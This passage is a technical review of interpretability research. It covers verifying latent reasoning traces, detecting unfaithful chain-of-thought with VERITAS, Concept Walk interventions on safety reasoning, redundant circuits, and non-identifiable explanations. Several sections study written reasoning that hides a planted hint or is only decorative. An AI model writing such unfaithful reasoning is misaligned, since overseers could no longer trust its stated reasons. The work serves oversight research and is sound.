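The meaningless step passes one of its three tests. The official tests of 22 − 5 replaced the last edit, which doesn't involve 22 or 5, with one that changed 22 to 21, and 22 − 5 passed all three. The program also found 22 + 17 = 39 at readout 4 and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer position. The first passed three tests and the second passed two.

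The program assembles a trace by starting from the step that produced the answer and working back through the steps that supplied its operands. It counts the trace as verified if every step passed a required number of the three tests. The researchers tried this on 460 questions whose numbers were all different and each fitted into a single token. For the questions that the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, the program verified a trace for 93 per cent when each step had to pass at least one test, 84 per cent when it had to pass at least two and 67 per cent when it had to pass all three. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower.

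The 67 per cent figure is the safest of these, because the medal example shows that a false step can pass a single test. The standard behind it may be too strict, though, because a failed test can mean that the model made a mistake on the edited question, not that the proposed step was wrong. When the researchers changed 5 to 6 in the medal question, for example, readout 2 correctly changed to 16, but the model then made the total 40 instead of 38 and answered 400.

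Success also depended on the model. The Llama version of Coconut scored up to 49 points lower than the GPT-2 version, while the two versions of CODI were within 8 points of each other. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that the latent reasoning in Coconut and CODI may be so readable because both learned from written solutions. A model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining might not encode its steps as words and numbers.

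### What a verified trace leaves open

The medal trace puts 17 before 39, but 39 was already the top number at readout 1, one position before 17 appeared. Changing 22 to 23 turned that early 39 into 41, the correct new total, so it wasn't a coincidence. The program left this readout out of the trace because none of the combinations it tried gives 39. The model may have worked out 17 in its earlier layers without leaving it in the final state, or it may have reached 39 another way, such as by doubling 22 and subtracting 5. Passing all the tests therefore doesn't establish the order of the steps.

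It doesn't establish causal use either, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe say. The change from 17 to 16 shows that the readout depends on the question in the way the step predicts, but the answer might not depend on the readout. To test that, an experimenter has to change the thought without changing the question.

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, ran a test of this kind on one-billion-parameter Llama models. They changed one number in a question to create a twin question with a different answer, then inserted the model's thought about the twin while the model answered the original. For twins that differed in an intermediate value, they recorded whether the thought visibly contained the twin's values and whether the answer changed to the twin's.

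| Model | Thought shows the twin's values | Answer follows the twin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| CODI | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% |
| FLaRe | 81.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% |

In Coconut, the values were often readable but the answer seldom followed them. This matches the averaging test, which hurt the Llama version of Coconut much less than the other models. It is also a reason for caution about the 65 to 71 per cent recovery rate, which covers a group of models that includes Coconut. In CODI, the answer followed the twin more often than the readout showed the twin's values, so the thoughts must carry information that the output layer doesn't reveal.

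Ouali and colleagues propose a method called FLaRe. An encoder learns to compress written solutions into eight vectors, and a decoder learns to turn the vectors back into text. The model then learns to generate such vectors from random noise, given a question, and to answer from them. When the model's answer followed the twin, the decoded text showed the twin's values in over 90 per cent of cases, compared with about 40 per cent for CODI.

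That is the closest match between trace and answer in this comparison, but it has two weaknesses. The decoder is a language model with three billion parameters, and it can turn a rough thought into a tidy solution. The inserted thought also encodes the twin's whole solution, including the final number, so the model could copy the answer without using the steps. Changing a single intermediate value in the encoded solution would better test whether the model uses the steps.

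None of these methods is good at finding branches that the model dropped. Forward chaining takes only the top number at each readout as a possible result, then discards every step that doesn't lead to the answer. For Bailey's question, it could at best produce a trace ending in 140, which would leave out the 60 that ranked sixth. The backtracking search can find the 60, but only if someone supplies the solution that leads to it. A verified trace is thus one account of how the model could have reached its answer, and doesn't show how many alternatives its thoughts contained.

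### Comparing written reasoning with internal readouts

Models that reason in words already produce a written trace, so the remaining task is to check whether it is faithful. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of unfaithful reasoning in the hidden states that accompany the text. Its detector, VERITAS, uses the Jacobian lens to track how those states change across layers and over the course of the reasoning.

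The researchers feed a question and its written reasoning to a model and record the hidden states at the ends of sentences and clauses. They divide the reasoning into five phases of equal length and average the states within each. Some questions have both a faithful and an unfaithful piece of reasoning. For these, they calculate the average difference at every layer $\ell$ and phase $p$:

$$\Delta_{\ell,p} = \mathrm{mean}_q\left(\bar h^{\,\mathrm{faithful}}_{q,\ell,p} - \bar h^{\,\mathrm{unfaithful}}_{q,\ell,p}\right)$$

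They then find the words whose J-lens vectors are closest in direction to $\Delta_{\ell,p}$ and call these words anchors. On one dataset, the anchors that best separated the two groups included "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess".

A new piece of reasoning gets three sets of features from its similarity to the anchors. Map records the overall similarity at each layer and phase, and Profile records the average similarity to each anchor. Dynamics measures whether the similarities keep changing in the same direction. If $r_\ell$ lists the similarities at layer $\ell$ in one phase, its value across layers is

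$$\cos\left(r_\ell - r_{\ell-1},\; r_{\ell-1} - r_{\ell-2}\right)$$

Suppose the similarities to two anchors go from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.1) and then to (0.3, 0.1). Both changes point the same way, so the value is 1. If the similarities had instead returned to (0.1, 0.1) in the last step, the value would be −1. The same calculation applies from phase to phase. A linear classifier combines all the features into a verdict.

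The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on faithful examples and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.50. For each dataset, it compares VERITAS with whichever of the seven other methods did best.

| Dataset | VERITAS, Qwen3-4B | Best other method | VERITAS, Llama 3.1 8B | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
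| AQuA (algebra) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

VERITAS scored highest in every comparison, though sometimes by a small margin. Wang and colleagues also reported the best-scoring of several feature combinations, which slightly overstates how well their method performs. On a different dataset, without retraining, VERITAS's balanced accuracy fell from about 0.72 to about 0.64. It kept 88 to 90 per cent of its original score, compared with the roughly 69 per cent that guessing would keep.

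### Where the labels came from

A detector can be no better than the labels it learns from, and the datasets in the table define unfaithfulness in two different ways.

BonaFide adds a misleading hint to each question and keeps only the reasoning that ends in the wrong answer the hint suggested. It labels the reasoning faithful if it acknowledges the hint and unfaithful if it doesn't. Of the 1,016 examples, 889 are unfaithful. The label rests partly on evidence outside the text, since the experimenters planted the hint and the answer follows it. But it covers only the omission of the hint and doesn't show whether the model used the other steps in the reasoning.

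The other four datasets come from *FaithCoT-Bench*, a benchmark by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025). They argue that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. Two experts labelled each example independently, discussed their disagreements and cross-checked each other's labels, discarding any case they couldn't settle. The most common signs were skipped steps (24 per cent) and explanations that selected only favourable evidence (20 per cent).

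The experts' final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This shows that they came to apply the same criteria to the text, but not that the criteria identify what happened inside the model, which can leave a step out of its written reasoning and still compute it. The labels are also related to correctness. From the counts that Shen and colleagues give, the experts judged 23 per cent of the reasoning behind correct answers unfaithful, compared with 52 per cent behind wrong ones. A detector could therefore do better than chance by recognising bad reasoning.

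Another problem is that VERITAS usually takes hidden states from a model that didn't write the reasoning. Ten models wrote the reasoning in BonaFide, and four wrote the reasoning in *FaithCoT-Bench*, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wang and colleagues replayed all of it through Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Of the four *FaithCoT-Bench* models, only Llama 3.1 8B was also used for the replay. When the models differ, the hidden states show how one model processes another's reasoning, and they can't show how the original model reached its answer. The two replay models also gave similar average scores, 0.749 and 0.737, as one would expect if much of the signal was in the text.

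The same doubt applies to their most direct comparison of words and hidden states. On TruthfulQA, they converted the words in each phase into J-lens coordinates and compared them with the readouts. The words and readouts changed in more similar ways when the reasoning was faithful, especially near the end. But a model represents the words of a text it reads, so some of this similarity would arise no matter who wrote the text.

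When asked to judge the text alone, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.58 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.50. These weak results don't prove that internal readouts work better than reading the text. Both judges were small models that answered without reasoning first, and a stronger judge might close much of the gap. On BonaFide, a competent reader should be able to tell from the text whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

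### Concept Walk and decorative reasoning

Concept Walk gets its labels from an intervention. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) use it in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* to ask whether a model's written reasoning affects its decision or is only decorative. Their test case is a music assistant that decides whether a playlist request is acceptable. The model, Qwen 3-4B, writes out its reasoning before it answers.

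The researchers first calculate a safety direction, the average hidden state for unsafe requests minus the average for safe ones. From the candidates at different layers and positions, they choose the one whose removal best stops the model from refusing unsafe requests, as long as it has little effect on safe ones. If $h_s$ is the average hidden state over reasoning step $s$ and $v$ is the safety direction, the Concept Walk is the sequence of values

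$$\alpha_s = \cos(h_s, v)$$

Halfway through the model's reasoning, the researchers insert a fluent but flawed step and let the model continue from there. For example, if the request is for a playlist celebrating fascist history, they insert the claim that musical taste is subjective, so the model can make it. If the final decision changes, they call the case "hard" and treat the reasoning as part of the computation. Otherwise, they call it "easy" and treat the reasoning as decorative.

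The inserted step shifted the safety values for many steps in hard cases, but only briefly in easy ones, where the values then returned to their original course. Li and colleagues show these patterns in average curves and individual examples, but do not test how well the curves would classify a new case. After they removed requests the model had misjudged, 752 safe and 437 unsafe requests remained. They advise caution about the unsafe hard cases because few were left.

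Unlike expert judgement, these labels show that the text can affect the decision, but they don't show that the original reasoning did. An easy case is also poor evidence that the written steps are decorative. If a model corrects a planted mistake in writing, the mistake would have no lasting effect, but that could be because the model used the written steps that followed it.

The difference between the curves also comes partly from the experiment's design. The researchers chose the safety direction because it influences refusals, and they defined hard cases as those where the decision to refuse or comply had changed. A lasting shift along that direction may simply reflect the new decision and the different text leading up to it. An experimenter could test whether the inserted step changes the decision through this shift by cancelling the shift immediately after the step, leaving the words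 unchanged, and checking whether the model returns to its original decision.

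## Whether more than one trace fits the same network

Most of the tests so far check a single trace against the network. Passing doesn't show how many other traces would also pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrow a term from statistics and call an explanation identifiable if only one candidate meets a fixed standard of validity. On the Valencia prompt, the candidates include a trace through Spain, a trace with a direct link to Madrid, and a trace with both.

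### Two routes that cover for each other

Suppose the network does have both routes. Each gives "Madrid" a score of 4, and the output is the larger of the two scores.

| Removed | Score for "Madrid" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| Country route | 4 | 0 |
| Direct link | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 4 |

A researcher who removes one route at a time would conclude that neither is used. Removing both destroys the answer, so the four rows together show that either route is enough by itself. The interaction between the routes is the joint loss minus the two separate losses, here 4 − 0 − 0 = 4. If the network had added the routes' scores instead, the total would have started at 8, each removal would have lowered it by 4, and the interaction would be zero.

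In the reverse experiment, restoring one route after removing both returns the score to 4. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) classes such pairs as OR gates, because either input is enough, and compares how well different methods find them. Methods that damage parts of an intact run find at most part of an OR gate, and those that rely on linear estimates miss it entirely. Methods that restore parts of a damaged run find the whole OR gate, but they have the same trouble with AND gates, where the output needs both inputs. Using both kinds of method makes it possible to find both kinds of gate.

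### Self-repair in language models

Real models compensate for damage in a similar way. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for it. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

Later work extended the finding from whole layers to single attention heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports self-repair across several model families and sizes on ordinary training text, especially for heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete but sometimes overshot the original effect, and its size varied from prompt to prompt. A single ablation can therefore understate what a head does, and a researcher can't correct for this with a fixed factor.

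A network can compensate for the removal of a component (self-repair) without having a second route to the answer. In GPT-2 Small, on the prompt about Mary and John that should end in "Mary", a few attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. Other heads, called negative heads, lower the score of a name they attend to. When researchers remove the name movers, the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and so suppress it less, which offsets part of the loss. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair on this task to two negative heads.

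### Removing the main heads first

The same task has become the standard test for finding backups, because earlier work had identified three name movers and eight backup heads in GPT-2 Small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally favours the right name over the other by a logit margin of 2.57. Removing all three name movers changes the margin by only 0.28. Removing them together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

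Their method, CoAx, starts from a set $S$ of components that the researcher already knows about. For every other component $u$, it measures how much more the removal of $u$ matters once $S$ has gone:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}})$$

Here $z_M$ denotes the model's output logits after removing the set $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits, with more weight on likely tokens.

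We can see what the subtraction adds by weakening the direct link in the Valencia example to a score of 3. Removing the link still doesn't change the output while the country route is there, and neither does removing an unrelated component that also has an activation of 3 but no connection to the output. Once the country route is gone, removing the direct link lowers the output by 3, while removing the unrelated component still has no effect. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, derivatives and single-ablation effects in the intact model, so no score built from those three quantities can separate them.

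CoAx ranked a true backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. But only 8 of the 141 candidate heads were backups, and some other heads also ranked highly, so a stricter score for the top of the ranking (1 if all eight came first) was 0.56. The researchers also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones whose removal did similar damage at a similar depth. Conditioning on the 16 best matches gave a ranking no better than chance, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much damage their removal does.

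This method can also miss routes. If the Valencia network had three equal routes, removing the country route would leave two that could each make up for the loss of the other, so both would score zero. The researcher would have to remove two routes to detect the third.

Joint ablation also does not show whether a backup route was already active in the normal run, as both Valencia routes are, or started contributing only after the main route was removed. To distinguish these cases, researchers can remove the main route while holding the backup's output at its value in the intact model. The answer would survive only if the backup was already contributing. When Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 Small, the margin fell sharply, so much of the backup heads' contribution appears only in response to the damage. A faithful trace of the normal run should not present that contribution as a second,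 parallel path.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough to search exhaustively so that they could count every explanation that passes the usual tests. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

Even this function has several possible algorithms. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", then accept either. The two algorithms compute different intermediate values, so their traces differ.

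Researchers can look for the algorithm in two ways. In the circuit-first strategy, they find a part of the network that reproduces the output on its own, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to label the neurons as logic gates that agreed with the activations, or about 45,500 labellings in all.

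The algorithm-first strategy is to propose an algorithm, then search for neurons that behave like its variables when an experimenter intervenes on them. The researchers tried only two algorithms on this network. Both fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways of matching their variables to neurons.

Some labellings differ in ways that hardly matter. In one circuit that the researchers list in full, the last neuron could be labelled "not P" or "Q and not P", where P and Q are the values of the two neurons before it. These gates disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens in that circuit on normal inputs. The choice between circuits matters more because two circuits can use different neurons. But if the network contains redundant routes, both circuits may describe something real, just as either Valencia route would reproduce "Madrid" without the other.

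As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit-first interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one algorithm-first placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce it further. This fits the idea that spare capacity allows rival explanations.

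Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, so the counts don't apply directly to one. The closest available test on a larger network used an image classifier that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The classifier is still very small by current standards, but the result gives no sign that the problem lessens as networks grow.

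### Swapping a variable between two inputs

The algorithm-first strategy relies on the interchange interventions of causal abstraction, which set a variable in the algorithm and the matching part of the network to the values they take on a second input. *Causal Abstraction* presents the theory as a common language for interpretability, a field that has to avoid "just-so" stories unconnected to how the model works.

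A small task shows what such a test can rule out. A network receives four items, grouped into two pairs, and has to decide whether the pairs are either both equal or both unequal. One possible algorithm compares the items in each pair separately and then checks whether the two results match.

| Items | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, red, blue, green | yes | no | no |
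| red, blue, green, green | no | yes | no |
| First list, with the first comparison taken from the second | no | no | yes |

The last row shows the interchange intervention, for which the algorithm predicts "yes". Neither list normally gives that answer, so the network can't produce it by copying an answer from the second run.

A rival algorithm might store only the first item and compute everything else in a single step. Both lists begin with red, so swapping the stored item changes nothing, and this algorithm predicts "no".

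The difficult part is finding where in the network a variable is. It may be spread over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates. They reserve some coordinates for the variable, swap those and convert the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\mathrm{second}})_{\mathrm{variable}},\; \phi(h_{\mathrm{first}})_{\mathrm{rest}}\big)$$

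The usual method trains $\phi$ until the swaps give the answers that the algorithm predicts. Most studies allow only linear maps, which amount to a rotation of the state, although the theory also permits nonlinear maps.

### When the map does the computing

If the map between a network and an algorithm is unrestricted, almost any algorithm fits the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, under fairly mild conditions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Each layer's state must identify the input it came from, and each possible answer must be reachable from some state at every layer. The network also needs enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

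The Valencia prompt shows why these conditions are enough. Suppose a network has only the direct link from city to capital. Its state after "Valencia" still identifies the city, so a powerful enough map can compute the country from that state and write "Spain" into a coordinate. When the experimenter replaces "Spain" with "France", the reverse map returns a state that makes the network output "Paris". The trace Valencia → Spain → Madrid therefore gets a perfect score, although the network never represented a country and the map supplied that step.

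The experiments went further than the theorem, because interchange interventions also succeeded in networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, the interventions worked perfectly even in models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, but the most complex map was close to perfect at every checkpoint, even before that step.

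The accuracy of linear maps in the same model rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. In a small network trained on the four-item task, linear maps worked less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, while nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly throughout. Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore makes it possible for the test to fail again, and a failure at one layer gives some evidence of where the variable is easy to read and change.

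Using only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly. If a model encodes a variable nonlinearly, a linear map may miss it and reject a correct trace. Linear maps can still capture some curved representations. For example, the circles that Llama uses for addition each lie in a plane, which a linear map can isolate. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that these maps had also learned some of the task.

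Testing a map on new data is a partial check. The nonlinear map did badly when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. This suggests that it had memorised how to get the right answers, because a map that had captured a real variable should still work for new names.

The concept swaps in Claude are less exposed to this problem because Gurnee and colleagues calculated the J-lens directions from ordinary text before running the swaps, and did not adjust them to make the swaps succeed. Without such fitting, a direction is unlikely to supply computation that the model doesn't do itself.

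### The same method on an untrained network

Random weights can also serve as a control for other methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The researchers had run so many comparisons without correcting for chance that some were bound to look significant.

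The proposed remedy for AI is to run the whole analysis again on networks that cannot contain the mechanism, such as copies of the model with random weights. If $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the explanation's score on the real network and $T^{(b)}$ its score on random copy $b$ out of $B$, then

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose 3 of 100 random copies score at least as high as the real network. Then $\hat p$ = 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get $\hat p$ below 0.05 if none of them scores as high as the real network.

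Probes can beat guessing even on a randomised network. Probes on BERT, an older Google language model, predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing at every layer. However, their accuracy at each layer was statistically indistinguishable from the accuracy of probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did distinguishably better than the randomised copies. Another probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The input embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation, and the last randomised layer still explained 38 per cent. The trained layers did better, so the model had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

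A probe that fails this test has given no evidence of anything the model learned to compute. The information may still be present, since words such as "terrible" survive a pass through random layers and a probe can find them there. Aswal and colleagues used the same general kind of control, but they removed the feedback from Coconut instead of removing all the training.

Randomising every weight tests whether training contributed anything, and randomising one block of layers tests whether that block did. Neither control shows which of two traces is right. A random network is unlikely to contain a route from Valencia to Madrid, so the trace through Spain and the trace with the direct link would both pass easily.

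### What helps when the routes really are parallel

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, a trace that mentions only the country route is enough to predict that the model will say "Madrid". But it would mislead someone trying to stop that answer, because disabling the route would have no effect. Uniqueness therefore matters when rival traces imply different results for the intended use.

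Preferring the simplest trace can rule out the correct one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that copies its input to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A trace with only A reproduces every normal output, and so does a trace with only B. Each is simpler than the correct trace, which includes both nodes. Because the two are symmetric, they are also equally simple, so the preference can't decide between them.

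Forcing each node to a value separates the candidates:

| | $X = 0$ | $X = 1$ | $X = 0$, A forced to 1 | $X = 0$, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trace with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trace with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trace with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the trace with both nodes matches the network in every column. Forcing A to 1 is an interchange intervention, because it gives A the value it would have had if $X$ were 1.

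Such swaps work better than removal here because the untouched route no longer supports the same answer as the edited one. In the Valencia network, putting France into the country route while leaving the direct link alone raises the score for "Paris" from 0 to 4, and "Madrid" stays at 4. An experimenter who records only the top answer might count this as a failed swap, but the two scores together reveal both routes. Some of the unsuccessful swaps in Claude could be cases of this kind, and the scores of the original and predicted answers would help identify them.

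The same reasoning applies to latent thoughts. Aswal and colleagues copied Coconut's thoughts from one ProsQA question into another, which should have pulled the model towards the first question's answer if any route through the thoughts was active. The copying had no effect, which is better evidence against a hidden redundant route than the removal test.

Linear maps and random networks help rule out traces that would fit almost anything, but they don't distinguish between traces that describe real routes. Several kinds of test are therefore better than one, and Barez and colleagues propose a framework that evaluates interpretability claims along five dimensions. For two suspected routes, the most useful combination of tests is to disable each one alone, disable both together, and give each in turn a value that leads to a different answer.

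This takes many more tests when nobody knows which components to pair. GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads, but these form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. CoAx avoids most of that search by starting from heads that researchers already know. In larger models, routes may also be redundant on some prompts and not on others, and no one can say in advance which interventions will distinguish the routes. When several traces pass the tests, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. By that standard, someone who has tested the Valencia network only on ordinary prompts would report that either route would be enough to produce "Madrid".
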